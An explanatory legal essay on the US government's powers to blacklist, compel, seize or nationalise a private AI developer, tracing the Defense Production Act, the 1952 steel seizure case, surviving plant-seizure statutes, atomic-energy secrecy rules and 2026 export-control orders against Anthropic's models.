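# Can a government nationalise or blacklist a private AI developer? The legal tools and their limits

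## What it means to take over or shut out a company

Nationalisation is a state's acquisition of a private company or its assets, with or without the owners' consent. Blacklisting, an informal term with no fixed legal meaning, is barring a company from government contracts, supply chains or a national market. Many measures lie between the two, and governments have used them on steel mills, banks, telephone equipment and social media apps. In the United States, almost all of these measures rest on laws that Congress passed for particular purposes, and a company that objects can usually ask a court whether officials stayed within those laws.

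AI developers joined the list in earnest in February 2026, when the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) fell out with Anthropic, the American maker of Claude. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon threatened to compel the company and then blacklisted it, and two courts have since reached opposite results under two similar statutes. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, treats the quarrel as one over who sets the limits of use. A developer can reasonably hold that its model should keep to the developer's values, and a military customer can reasonably reply that no vendor should have a veto over lawful operations, but neither position settles what the government may do about the disagreement.

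### The measures, from mildest to most forceful

The mildest option is for an agency to stop buying from the company, a decision that binds only that agency. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940) the Supreme Court held that the government may choose its suppliers much as a private buyer does. Congress later added rules on competitive bidding, but federal contracts still commonly allow an agency to end them for its own convenience if it pays for the work already done.

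Excluding a supplier has wider effects, because the government's other contractors may also have to keep that supplier's products out of what they sell to the state. The most important form of exclusion for AI is the supply-chain risk designation, a formal finding that someone could use a supplier's products to harm government systems. Under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, the Pentagon can exclude suppliers from national security systems. A similar power for heads of agencies is in 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

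If a company will not sell the state its product, or will not sell it soon enough, the president can use the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law, to put defence orders ahead of the company's other work. This is usually done through a priority order, which the company must accept and fill before its other orders, with limited exceptions. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, these orders are rated DO or DX. DX orders go ahead of DO orders, and both go ahead of unrated orders. During the COVID-19 pandemic, federal agencies used this power to get masks and ventilators on the government's timetable. The company gets paid and keeps its owners and managers, but it loses control over which orders it fills first. The same part of the DPA also purports to let the president allocate materials, services and facilities across the economy.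 As of the Institute's paper, no president had used this much broader power since the end of the Cold War.

In a forced sale, a state makes the owner choose between selling to an acceptable buyer and losing access to the market, as the US government did with TikTok's Chinese owner. The state acquires nothing, and the business stays intact. The main emergency power in this area, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), lets the president block dealings with a foreign interest during a declared emergency, so it is a poor fit for an American company with American owners.

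The government can also buy a stake in a company, as it did in 2025 when it took 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel with the company's agreement. Seizure goes further. The state takes possession and control of a business, often temporarily, but the owners keep title. President Truman did this to most of the American steel industry in 1952, until the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to. Nationalisation in the strict sense goes further still and transfers title to the state. American law treats this as a taking, a government acquisition of private property for which the Constitution requires just compensation.

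This order follows how much of the company the state ends up holding, but a larger state holding does not necessarily mean more harm to the company. The Reuters columnist Mike Dolan noted in *Automatic for the people?* (2026) that Intel's shares had quintupled within a year of the government's purchase. An exclusion transfers no shares, yet it can ruin a firm that depends on public contracts.

### Ownership and control

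Company law has never required a company's owners to run it, and Anthropic separates ownership from control to an extreme degree. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned public share sale, divides the stock into five classes. Ordinary investors get Class A shares, with one vote each. Strategic business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which generally carry no votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, holds Class T shares, which generally let it elect and remove a majority of the directors. A single Class F share, which goes to a company belonging to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the other directors. Employees get a fifth class with votes on a few matters. The Class T, Class F and employee shares carry no claim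 on profits.

A government that bought every Class A share on the market would own a large part of the company's value, but it would be in the minority on every ordinary vote and could not choose most of the board. To gain control through shares, it would have to acquire the two small classes that are worth nothing as investments. According to Dolan, nobody has settled how a government with a large minority stake in any company would use its influence, or whether it would keep buying until it had control.

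The reverse, control without ownership, has already happened. In mid-2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block access to two models, Mythos and Fable, and allowed it to restore access some weeks later, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. The stated concern was a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic thought the problem too limited to justify broad restrictions. The essay also finds that nobody could say which official had the authority to decide, and that cloud companies, developers, intelligence agencies and the White House seem to have improvised. The government held no shares in Anthropic and seized nothing, yet for a time it decided whether the company could sell its main products. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI and cyber security, lists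 export controls among the ways a home state can withdraw models that other countries depend on.

Writers on AI policy call this middle ground "soft nationalisation", but they use the phrase in two quite different ways. In the first, it means a gradual build-up of control with ownership left alone. The Cairo Review's essay gives the fullest version, a staged escalation:

- The state gains visibility through reporting duties, model evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters.
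- It then makes permission conditional, with a say over who may use risky capabilities and over the release of model weights.
- Finally it integrates the developer into its own operations, through classified projects, secure facilities and priority access to hardware and power.

On this account, outright takeover becomes a serious option only if all the earlier measures fail or a crisis strikes. An executive order of June 2026 fits the beginning of this sequence. Under it, the government asks developers for access to their most capable models 30 days before release, and developers may decline.

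In the second usage, soft nationalisation means the state taking a financial share. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, contrasts "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright government ownership, with "soft" forms such as equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships, and rejects both. This is close to the opposite of the first sense, because a non-voting stake gives the state money but no control, while a duty to submit models before release gives it some control but no money. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, groups equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government orders, export controls and national-security vetoes together and concludes that the nationalisation of AI has already begun. A definition that wide would also count US farms and aircraft makers as nationalised decades ago. The broad usage describes a real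 trend, but it obscures the legal question, because each of these measures needs its own legal authority and has its own limits.

People disagree about how far those limits would hold in an emergency. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who reports spending a few years on the technical side of a leading AI company, assumes that a sufficiently motivated government can rewrite the law or invoke emergency powers until it gets its way. That is plausible if Congress agrees, but less so if a president acts alone. The Supreme Court struck down Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War.

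### What an AI developer consists of

An AI developer is harder to take over than a steelmaker, whose main asset is a plant that any new owner can use to make steel. The developer's central asset is its model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model. The developer's other assets include its code, its training data and the know-how of its staff, much of which exists only in their heads.

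AI developers often use computers that other companies own. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX on terms running into 2029, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The SpaceX arrangements come to about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an investment newsletter by capefearadvisors, also lists a Google deal reported at up to a million chips. A state that took over Anthropic would therefore acquire leases it had to pay for and very few of the machines it would need.

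| Part of the developer | Measures that reach it | Where they stop |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Compelled access, export controls, a taking | The developer can keep a copy unless the law also forbids that; export controls generally do not cover software already open to the public |
| Code, data and methods | Secrecy rules, export controls, a taking | Another team may be unable to use them without the people who wrote them |
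| Rented computers | Priority and allocation orders to the cloud company or chipmaker | Taking the developer yields only its leases |
| Staff | Visa rules, security clearances, pay | Nobody can order a researcher to stay |
| Customers and contracts | Exclusion from procurement, market bans | A procurement ban leaves most private sales alone |
| Shares and board seats | Purchase, or a forced sale where the owner is foreign | Votes may sit in a separate class of stock |

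A government could shut out private developers by controlling the supply of chips. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points to the Defense Production Act, which gives the US government power over the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. If the government used that power to claim the necessary chips for its own project, private companies could no longer train the most capable models. The effect would resemble nationalisation, though no company would change hands. The Institute for Law & AI considers a milder version, in which officials allocate chips only to developers that meet licensing conditions. It calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the statute and considers it unlikely.

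Staff are harder to take over, because hardly any legal power reaches them directly. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude, and California, where most of the leading developers are based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a rival. jhallard argues that the most valuable researchers are also the hardest to keep, because many are already rich and many chose their employer out of conviction. In his scenario, a developer yields to government orders, a few senior people leave, the rest work more slowly, and the state ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind. Even if the state forces the developer to hand over a copy of its best current model, that copy loses its edge within about three months. This is an insider's thought experiment, and no actual case supports it yet. However, Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include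 blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic lists failure to keep key staff among the risks to investors.

jhallard also names the weak point in his own argument. Every leading developer is trying to automate its research, and a company that runs on fifteen executives and a large number of AI agents would be far easier to command than one that depends on two hundred irreplaceable people. Anthropic's models already contribute to its research and development, so the protection that staff give a developer may not last.

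### What an American court asks

When a company sues over any of these measures, the court may have to decide whether a statute allowed the measure, whether officials followed the required procedure, and whether the Constitution forbids what they did.

The government has to show which statute gives it the power to act. A president can sometimes rely on the Constitution alone, but the steel ruling left little room for that over private property within the United States. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what a statute means and no longer accept an agency's reading merely because the text is unclear.

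The procedures an agency must follow come partly from the particular statute, which may require written findings, notice to the company or a report to Congress, and partly from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). This 1946 law governs how federal agencies make decisions and lets people harmed by a final decision challenge it in court. Judges must set aside a decision that exceeds the agency's statutory power, skips a required procedure, violates the Constitution or is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". To pass the arbitrary-and-capricious test, the agency must have examined the relevant facts and explained how they support its choice. The court considers only the reasons the agency gave at the time, not better ones that lawyers think of later. In the leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Reagan administration had scrapped a rule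 requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in cars, saying the belts would do little good. The Supreme Court set the decision aside because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone.

A win of this kind may not last, because the agency can reach the same result again with better reasons. The APA does not cover the president's own acts, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from it. It also does not provide damages, so an owner who wants compensation for a taking ordinarily brings a separate claim in the Court of Federal Claims.

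The Constitution adds limits that the government cannot overcome by improving its paperwork. Due process requires the government to give a person or company notice and a chance to respond before depriving them of a protected interest. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company ordered to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon was entitled to see the unclassified evidence against it and have a chance to rebut it. The First Amendment bars officials from punishing a contractor for its speech on public matters. Congress may not pass a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without trial.

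Judges examine each point less closely when national security is involved. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), which concerned a worker at a submarine base who lost his job because he was denied a security clearance, the Supreme Court observed that courts traditionally stay out of military and security decisions "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Under this practice, called judicial deference, a court accepts the executive's assessment of a danger that it would otherwise test closely. The argument for deference is that judges see little of the intelligence, have no training in weighing foreign threats, and do not answer to voters if they guess wrong. The argument against it is that officials can cite national security in almost any dispute, and that the company often cannot see the evidence.

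Courts defer most to the government's predictions of harm, and much less to its reading of a statute or the honesty of its stated reason. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the official explanation for a census decision because the record showed that the Commerce Secretary had decided first and looked for a reason afterwards. A company challenging a security designation therefore has a better chance if it argues that the statute does not cover its case, or that the risk was a pretext, than if it disputes how large the risk is.

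Other legal systems differ, especially those where parliament is supreme. In the United Kingdom, for example, courts can make a minister follow an Act but cannot strike the Act down.

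## The steel seizure of 1952 and the plant-seizure laws that remain

The leading American case on government seizure of private companies began as a wage dispute. In late 1951 the big steelmakers and the United Steelworkers union could not agree on a new contract, and the union gave notice that it would strike when the old one expired on 31 December. American troops were fighting in Korea. President Truman sent the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body that could recommend terms but not impose them, and the union postponed its strike while the Board worked. The union accepted the terms the Board recommended in March 1952, but the companies refused them and wanted a price increase that Truman thought would wreck his controls on inflation. The union then called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April.

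A few hours before the deadline, Truman signed an order directing the Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The encyclopedia entry *Executive Order 10340* gives the number of companies as eighty-seven. In a broadcast that evening, transcribed by the Truman Library, he said he would be breaking his oath of office if he left troops in the field without weapons and ammunition.

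The order, printed in full as an appendix to the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), left much of the mills' business running as before. Sawyer made the company presidents operating managers for the United States, and they went on collecting revenue and paying bills. They could also pay dividends unless he told them not to. Sawyer gained the power to set wages and working conditions. The owners kept title, and he had to return each mill once he judged that the government no longer needed it.

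Truman's evidence of an emergency was strong. Defense Secretary Robert Lovett swore that 84 per cent of the output of certain alloy steels went into military equipment, and that 35 per cent of another type went into ammunition, most of it for Korea. The companies offered no evidence to rebut him, but argued that the president lacked the power to seize their mills however great the need. The morning after the seizure, Truman told Congress what he had done. He wrote again twelve days later to say that Congress could reject his course, but it took no action. On 30 April a federal judge ordered the government to return the mills. An appeals court suspended that order the same day, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three.

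### Why Truman lost

Justice Hugo Black, writing for the majority, began with the rule that the president's power to issue such an order must come from an Act of Congress or the Constitution. The government did not claim that a statute authorised the seizure. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 and title II of the DPA let the president take private property on certain conditions, but the government admitted that he had not met them. It called the DPA's procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming for the crisis which was at hand". In 1947, while writing the Taft-Hartley Act on labour relations, Congress had also considered a general power to seize strike-bound plants, but the House voted it down by more than three to one.

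The only remaining source of authority was the Constitution. The government cited the president's position as commander in chief, the clause that gives him the executive power, and his duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Black answered that command of the armed forces does not include the power to take private property at home to keep a labour dispute from stopping production. The duty to execute laws did not authorise the seizure either, because it assumes that somebody else has made them. Truman's order gave reasons for a policy, set the policy as a rule and told an official to write regulations under it, and Black regarded all of this as legislating. He had no doubt that Congress could have authorised the same seizure.

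The government also argued that the companies should accept the seizure and sue for money afterwards. Black rejected this, partly because the damage done by running someone else's business is hard to price, and partly because earlier cases made it doubtful that owners could recover anything for an unauthorised taking. Owners can therefore ask a judge to stop an unauthorised seizure while it is under way, which gives them far more leverage than a claim for damages years later.

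Four justices joined Black's opinion, but all four wrote separately, and most of them gave narrower reasons than his. Felix Frankfurter and Harold Burton stressed that Congress had considered this kind of emergency and withheld the power to seize. Frankfurter left open whether a president could order a short seizure that ended automatically unless Congress approved it, and Burton left open the case of an imminent invasion or attack. Tom Clark voted against Truman without joining Black. He believed that the president has extensive emergency powers, whose reach depends on the gravity of the crisis, but must follow any procedure Congress has laid down.

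Chief Justice Fred Vinson and two colleagues would have upheld the seizure. Congress had approved the defence treaties and since June 1950 had voted $130 billion for defence and military aid, and Vinson thought a president who had to carry out those programmes could keep steel production going until Congress decided what to do. Counting Clark, four of the nine justices accepted some emergency power over private industry. Where Congress has said nothing on the subject, *Youngstown* therefore protects a company less than Black's opinion alone suggests.

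### Jackson's three categories and an AI company

Later courts have relied less on Black's opinion than on the one by Justice Robert Jackson, who had been Franklin Roosevelt's Attorney General. He argued that presidential power rises and falls with what Congress has done, and sorted cases into three groups:

- **Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication.** The president's power is at its greatest, and anyone who challenges him carries a heavy burden.
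- **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
- **The act goes against the expressed or implied will of Congress.** The president's power is "at its lowest ebb", and he can win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Jackson placed the steel seizure in the last group. Congress had left Truman no gap to fill, since it had already provided for seizing plants that fail to fill government orders (section 18), condemning facilities the government needs (the DPA), and dealing with strikes that threaten the whole economy (Taft-Hartley). The Supreme Court adopted Jackson's scheme in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) but cautioned that real cases fall along a spectrum. Presidents rarely win when they act against the will of Congress. One did in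 *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), but that case was about recognising foreign governments, which has little to do with taking over a business.

Suppose a president issued the 1952 order today against an AI developer, giving as the reason that the developer would not supply its model to the armed forces on acceptable terms. The Secretary of Commerce would take possession, and the executives would stay on as operating managers. If the president had first placed a valid order under section 18 and the developer had refused it, the president could claim the authority of Congress. The developer would then have to argue that the wording of section 18 does not cover an AI model.

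If the president had skipped that step, his lawyers would say that Congress has never considered the seizure of AI developers, so the case belongs in Justice Jackson's "zone of twilight". The developer would reply that section 18 is still law, that it covers producers who refuse to supply the military, and that the president has ignored its conditions. The developer's argument is stronger. It could add that Congress let the DPA's seizure power expire. The Taft-Hartley vote would help it less, because that vote was about strikes.

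Jackson also wrote that the president has no military prerogative to seize property without support of law merely because it is important, or even essential, to the armed forces. On his view, a finding that frontier models are vital to national security would not be enough to authorise a seizure.

A president would have a stronger legal case for stopping a model than for obtaining it. No general seizure statute covers a privately owned AI system that is dangerous in itself, so the government could argue more plausibly that Congress has been silent. If the system were already taking part in an attack, Clark's test would favour the president, and the case would be close to the one Burton left open. A court's ruling would still be hard to predict. Jackson's opinion raised the suspicion that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies", and a judge who shared that concern would want to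 know why the president had no time to ask Congress.

### Wartime seizures under statutes

Truman's lawyers cited a long history of seizures, but most of it supported the companies. Frankfurter counted at least sixteen times since 1916 that Congress had authorised the executive to seize production, transport, communications or storage facilities. Each time, Congress had set limits, such as a defined emergency, an end date or a requirement that the owner had first refused to supply the government.

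President Wilson seized eleven industrial facilities around the First World War, each time under a statute or what his officials took to be one. The government took over the gunmaker Smith & Wesson on 13 September 1918, after the company failed to deliver on a compulsory order placed the week before. On the same day it served an order on the Federal Enameling & Stamping Company in Pennsylvania and seized the plant. Clark used these cases to argue that Truman could have ordered steel under section 18 and seized the mills quickly once they stopped, and the government never explained why he had not.

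Roosevelt made twelve seizures before June 1943. Existing law authorised three, and six came after Congress had declared war. The other three, all between June and December 1941, resembled Truman's. The best known was the seizure of North American Aviation's aircraft plant in California. Jackson had defended it as Attorney General, and in 1952 he had to explain how it differed from Truman's. He said that North American was under contract to supply the military, a 1940 statute allowed the seizure of plants that refused government orders, the owners had all but consented, and strikers were keeping workers away from government-owned machinery. He added that his earlier advocacy should not bind him as a judge.

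In June 1943 Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act, which gave the president express power to seize plants, and many more seizures followed. The most contested involved Montgomery Ward, a mail-order retailer that sold sewing machines and refrigerators. The ABA Journal's *April 8, 1952* describes thirty soldiers marching into its Chicago headquarters in April 1944 because management had ignored an order to recognise a union. When Roosevelt seized its property again that December, the company argued that a shop is not a plant that produces anything. A district judge agreed, but an appeals court read "production" to include distribution and upheld the seizure. The Supreme Court later set the case aside as moot, so the ruling has little force as precedent, but it shows how broadly judges may read such words during a war.

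Truman had used the 1943 Act to seize the soft-coal mines in 1946. His order, *Authorizing the Secretary of the Interior to Take Possession*, rested on findings that strikes would impede the war effort and the transition to peace. The power to seize under the Act ended that December, and he took the steel mills in 1952 without a statute authorizing it.

### The laws still on the books

The DPA's requisition title would have been the most useful of these laws against an AI developer, but it lapsed in 1953. The others remain in force.

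| Law | When the president may use it | What the government may take |
|---|---|---|
| DPA title II, section 201 (lapsed in 1953) | An immediate defence need that no other supply could meet, after efforts to get the property on fair terms had failed | Equipment, supplies, materials and facilities; land and buildings through condemnation |
| Section 18 of the Selective Service Act, 50 U.S.C. § 3816 | At any time, if he finds that national security calls for prompt delivery and the producer refuses or fails to fill a formal order | Any "plant, mine, or other facility" of that producer |
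| Industrial mobilisation, 10 U.S.C. § 4882 (formerly § 2538) | War or imminent war, once a producer refuses an order | A plant that makes arms, ammunition or necessary military supplies, or that the government could readily convert to do so |
| Wartime procurement, 50 U.S.C. § 82 | War | A factory whose owner, as a contractor for ships or war material, refuses to carry out a contract that the president has changed |
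| Radio power, 47 U.S.C. § 606(c) | A proclaimed war, threat of war, public peril, disaster or other national emergency, or to preserve neutrality | Radio stations and some transmitting devices, to use, control or close |
| Wire power, 47 U.S.C. § 606(d) | A proclaimed war or threat of war | Facilities for wire communication, to use, control or close |

Title II of the DPA covered personal property as well as land, and its list of equipment, supplies and materials was broad enough that a lawyer could have argued it included model weights. It also let the government take the property itself, whereas the surviving laws only let it run the factory. Title II has since lapsed. The government can still place priority orders under the DPA, and a company that disobeys one can face prosecution, but the Act no longer lets the president take over the company.

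Section 18, headed *Utilization of industry* in the U.S. Code, is the strongest of the laws that remain, mainly because it requires neither war nor a declared emergency. It applies when the government orders "articles or materials" whose procurement Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the old Atomic Energy Commission. The company must put the order ahead of its other work. If it refuses, delivers late, or does not supply the quantity, kind and quality ordered, the president may take immediate possession of its facility and operate it. The company receives rent, and an officer who wilfully disobeys risks three years in prison.

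The word "exclusively" does not protect a developer merely because the developer also has civilian customers. Steelmakers had many civilian customers, and Clark still thought section 18 would have worked against them, because the government could have ordered just the steel it needed for weapons. The phrase "articles or materials" is a better defence. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a trade statute means material things and excludes digital files sent over the internet, and model weights are digital files. The government would respond with *Microsoft v. AT&T* (2007), a patent case in which the Supreme Court distinguished software in the abstract, which could not be a "component" of a computer, from a copy on a disk, which could. On that reasoning, officials could try to order drives containing the weights.

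A court might still hesitate to find such a large power in a 1948 law about military supplies. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency could claim a major new power under an old statute, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh has since questioned whether that requirement applies to national security.

Even a valid order for weights would not let the president seize the weights themselves. He may seize a "plant, mine, or other facility", and under the usual rules of interpretation the last phrase means places similar to plants and mines. A data centre would probably qualify, and the Montgomery Ward case suggests that a wartime court would read the phrase broadly. However, the facility has to be the developer's own, and leading developers rent much of their computing from other companies. The government would then need to argue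 that a lease is enough, or place its order with the cloud company, which may have no right to hand over a customer's model. If officials did take control of a developer's own machines, they would have access to the weights, but the section has no rule on whether they could keep a copy after returning the facility.

The words "kind or quality" could matter as much as the word "articles". If the Pentagon ordered a model without certain restrictions and the developer offered its standard one, the government could call that a failure to supply what it had ordered. The section also covers a facility not yet used for such goods, if the president finds that the facility could readily be converted. The developer would say that retraining a model is designing a new product, which is hard to reconcile with a law about getting goods delivered promptly.

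Section 18 is also slow for large orders. Since 1973, the government has had to submit any order worth more than $25 million to the armed services committees of both houses, then wait sixty days while Congress is in session. The same amendment lets either house block the order by resolution. That veto is almost certainly void since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), in which the Supreme Court held that one house acting alone cannot overrule the executive, but the notice and waiting requirements may well survive. An order for a frontier model could easily exceed $25 million, so a president facing an emergency might find section 18 as cumbersome as Truman's lawyers found the DPA.

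The Title 10 power has no such waiting period. *Industrial mobilization* is now section 4882 of that title of the U.S. Code, after a defence act of 2021 renumbered the former section 2538. It allows orders for any type of "products or materials" the company can produce, and "products" suits software better than "articles" does. The seizure clause is narrower. It covers only a plant equipped to manufacture, or readily convertible to manufacturing, arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies for the armed forces", and it applies only if the company refuses an order, whereas under section 18 failing to fill one is enough. A model that military planners depend on might count as a necessary supply, but it is hard to call a software company's office a manufacturing plant. The main limit is that the power applies only when the country is at war or war is imminent. The section does not mention a declaration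 of war, so a president could claim on his own judgement that war was imminent, but he would have to be willing to say so in public.

The wartime procurement law is older still. Its provision on taking a contractor's factory, in the *War and National Defense* title of the U.S. Code, applies only to "ships or war material". Congress wrote it with shipyards in mind, and of these laws it fits a trained model worst. But the government can also use it to place compulsory orders. In January 1991, as the Gulf War approached, President George H. W. Bush delegated the ordering powers under this law, section 18 and the forerunners of section 4882 to his officials, in an executive order that the U.S. Code reprints. An agency would therefore not have to create a process for compulsory orders from scratch.

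The communications power differs in that the president can use it to close a facility as well as to run one. Under section 606 of the U.S. Code's title on telecommunications, the president can use this power over radio once a national emergency has been proclaimed. In June 1941 the Justice Department advised that the law already allowed Roosevelt to take over the country's radio stations. Congress extended the power to wire facilities in January 1942, a few weeks after Pearl Harbor, but only during war or the threat of war. Control of wire facilities must end within six months after the war or threat ends, or sooner if both houses of Congress decide.

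A trained model is not a "station" or "facility for wire communication" under any reading of those terms. However, developers sell access to their models over the internet, and the Communications Act defines wire communication to include the apparatus and services incidental to sending a signal. The government could argue that this definition covers the network equipment in a data centre. A developer would say that it uses the network as any other customer does, and that Congress in 1942 was thinking of telephone and telegraph lines. If the government won, it could cut the developer off from its users for as long as the threat of war lasted, but it would still have no right to the model's weights.

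## Atomic energy and secrecy orders: technology put under state control by statute

The plant-seizure laws let a president run a private business temporarily. Congress went much further with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made a whole technology a state monopoly. Truman signed it a year after the bombing of Hiroshima.

A new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the bomb programme from the Army on 1 January 1947. The Act made the Commission the owner of all fissile material in the country (the enriched uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction), including any produced later. The Commission also owned every plant that could make such material in quantity. Universities and companies could keep small research facilities if the Commission thought they could not produce enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Companies could still mine uranium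 but needed a licence to sell the ore. General Electric and Union Carbide staffed and ran government plants under contract.

The Act also controlled information. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power, except what the Commission judged safe to publish. Unlike ordinary government secrets, restricted data was secret without an official deciding to classify it. A physicist who worked out a bomb design at home, with no government money, held a secret from the moment of writing it down. Lawyers call this "born secret". Passing on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty.

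The government tried to enforce the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rule against a publisher in 1979. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its writer had based on unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge stopped publication anyway, but the government dropped the case some months later, after a newspaper had printed similar material. No appeals court ever decided whether Congress can make a private person's own ideas secret.

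The 1946 Act also banned patents on inventions useful solely for producing fissile material or for atomic weapons, and revoked any that already existed. Anyone who made an invention useful for either purpose had to report it. The Commission set up a Patent Compensation Board of its own employees to hear claims for payment. The Board considered how new, useful and important the invention was and how much federal money had gone into it. Payment could take years. Enrico Fermi and his Italian colleagues had patented a way of slowing neutrons before the United States entered the war, but the Commission did not agree a $300,000 settlement with them until 1953.

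The government's monopoly on atomic energy did not last long. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and own reactors under federal licence, gave firms with permits access to some restricted data, and allowed ordinary patents on civilian uses. The government kept title to the fuel until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964. The restricted data category still exists, as does the ban on patents for inventions useful only in atomic weapons.

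The Institute for Law & AI has considered whether officials could stretch the surviving rules to cover AI. An advanced model might work out restricted data from public sources, even if nobody designed it to. The Energy Department could then declare that models failing certain safety tests are likely to do this, and require a permit for them. The Attorney General can already ask a court to block expected violations. The Institute thinks this is somewhat unlikely, partly because a court might treat the permit as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens. It would also be hard to prove in advance that a developer had reason to believe its model would help a foreign state. The definition of restricted data covers only nuclear matters, so a developer could also argue that it complies once its model refuses to discuss bomb design.

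### Secrecy orders on private inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers any technology, but it depends on the inventor applying for a patent. It works as follows:

1. The Patent Office screens new applications. If its staff think publication might harm national security, they show the application to the Pentagon, the Energy Department or another agency that the president has designated for this purpose.
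2. If one of those agencies concludes that disclosure would be detrimental, the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent.
3. The inventor may not publish the invention, or describe it to anyone who did not already know of it, without a permit. Wilful disclosure carries up to two years in prison, and the Patent Office can treat the invention as abandoned.
4. An order lasts up to a year in peacetime, but the agency can renew it indefinitely. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.
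5. Once the Patent Office says the application would otherwise have succeeded, the inventor can claim compensation from the agency that asked for the order, both for the harm done by secrecy and for any use the government makes of the invention. If they cannot agree, the agency may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest.

Just over 6,000 secrecy orders were in force at the end of September 2022, most of them renewals, according to Patent Office figures obtained by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks government secrecy.

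Cryptography has been contentious under this law. In 1978 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, prompted secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and on a voice scrambler by a group of inventors in Seattle. Both orders became public, and the government withdrew them within months. The NSA then turned to persuasion. In 1981 a panel of academics, set up at its urging, recommended that researchers voluntarily send their cryptography papers to the agency before publication.

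### Export controls on model weights

Export controls are the nearest thing the United States has to a secrecy law for AI. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them, mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS can put an item on a control list, and anyone exporting it to certain destinations then needs a licence. Sending a file abroad counts as an export. So does showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which lawyers call a "deemed export".

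In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS added model weights to its export control list as category 4E091. The category covered closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, if they were trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also extended to some weights produced abroad. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. On 19 November 2026, a new rule formally removed the category, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A developer therefore needs no licence to send closed weights to most countries, unless the recipient or the intended use triggers another restriction.

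The Commerce Department can still impose a licence requirement on a single company, with immediate effect, by sending it a private "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, but never so broadly as in the June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos. The letter of 12 June required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic took both models down for everyone. A second letter, on 26 June, let listed organisations use Mythos again and recorded that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government" on standards and releases, according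 to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June, though Mythos returned only to US organisations that the government had approved. In July the head of BIS told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law required no such review, according to S&P Global (2026).

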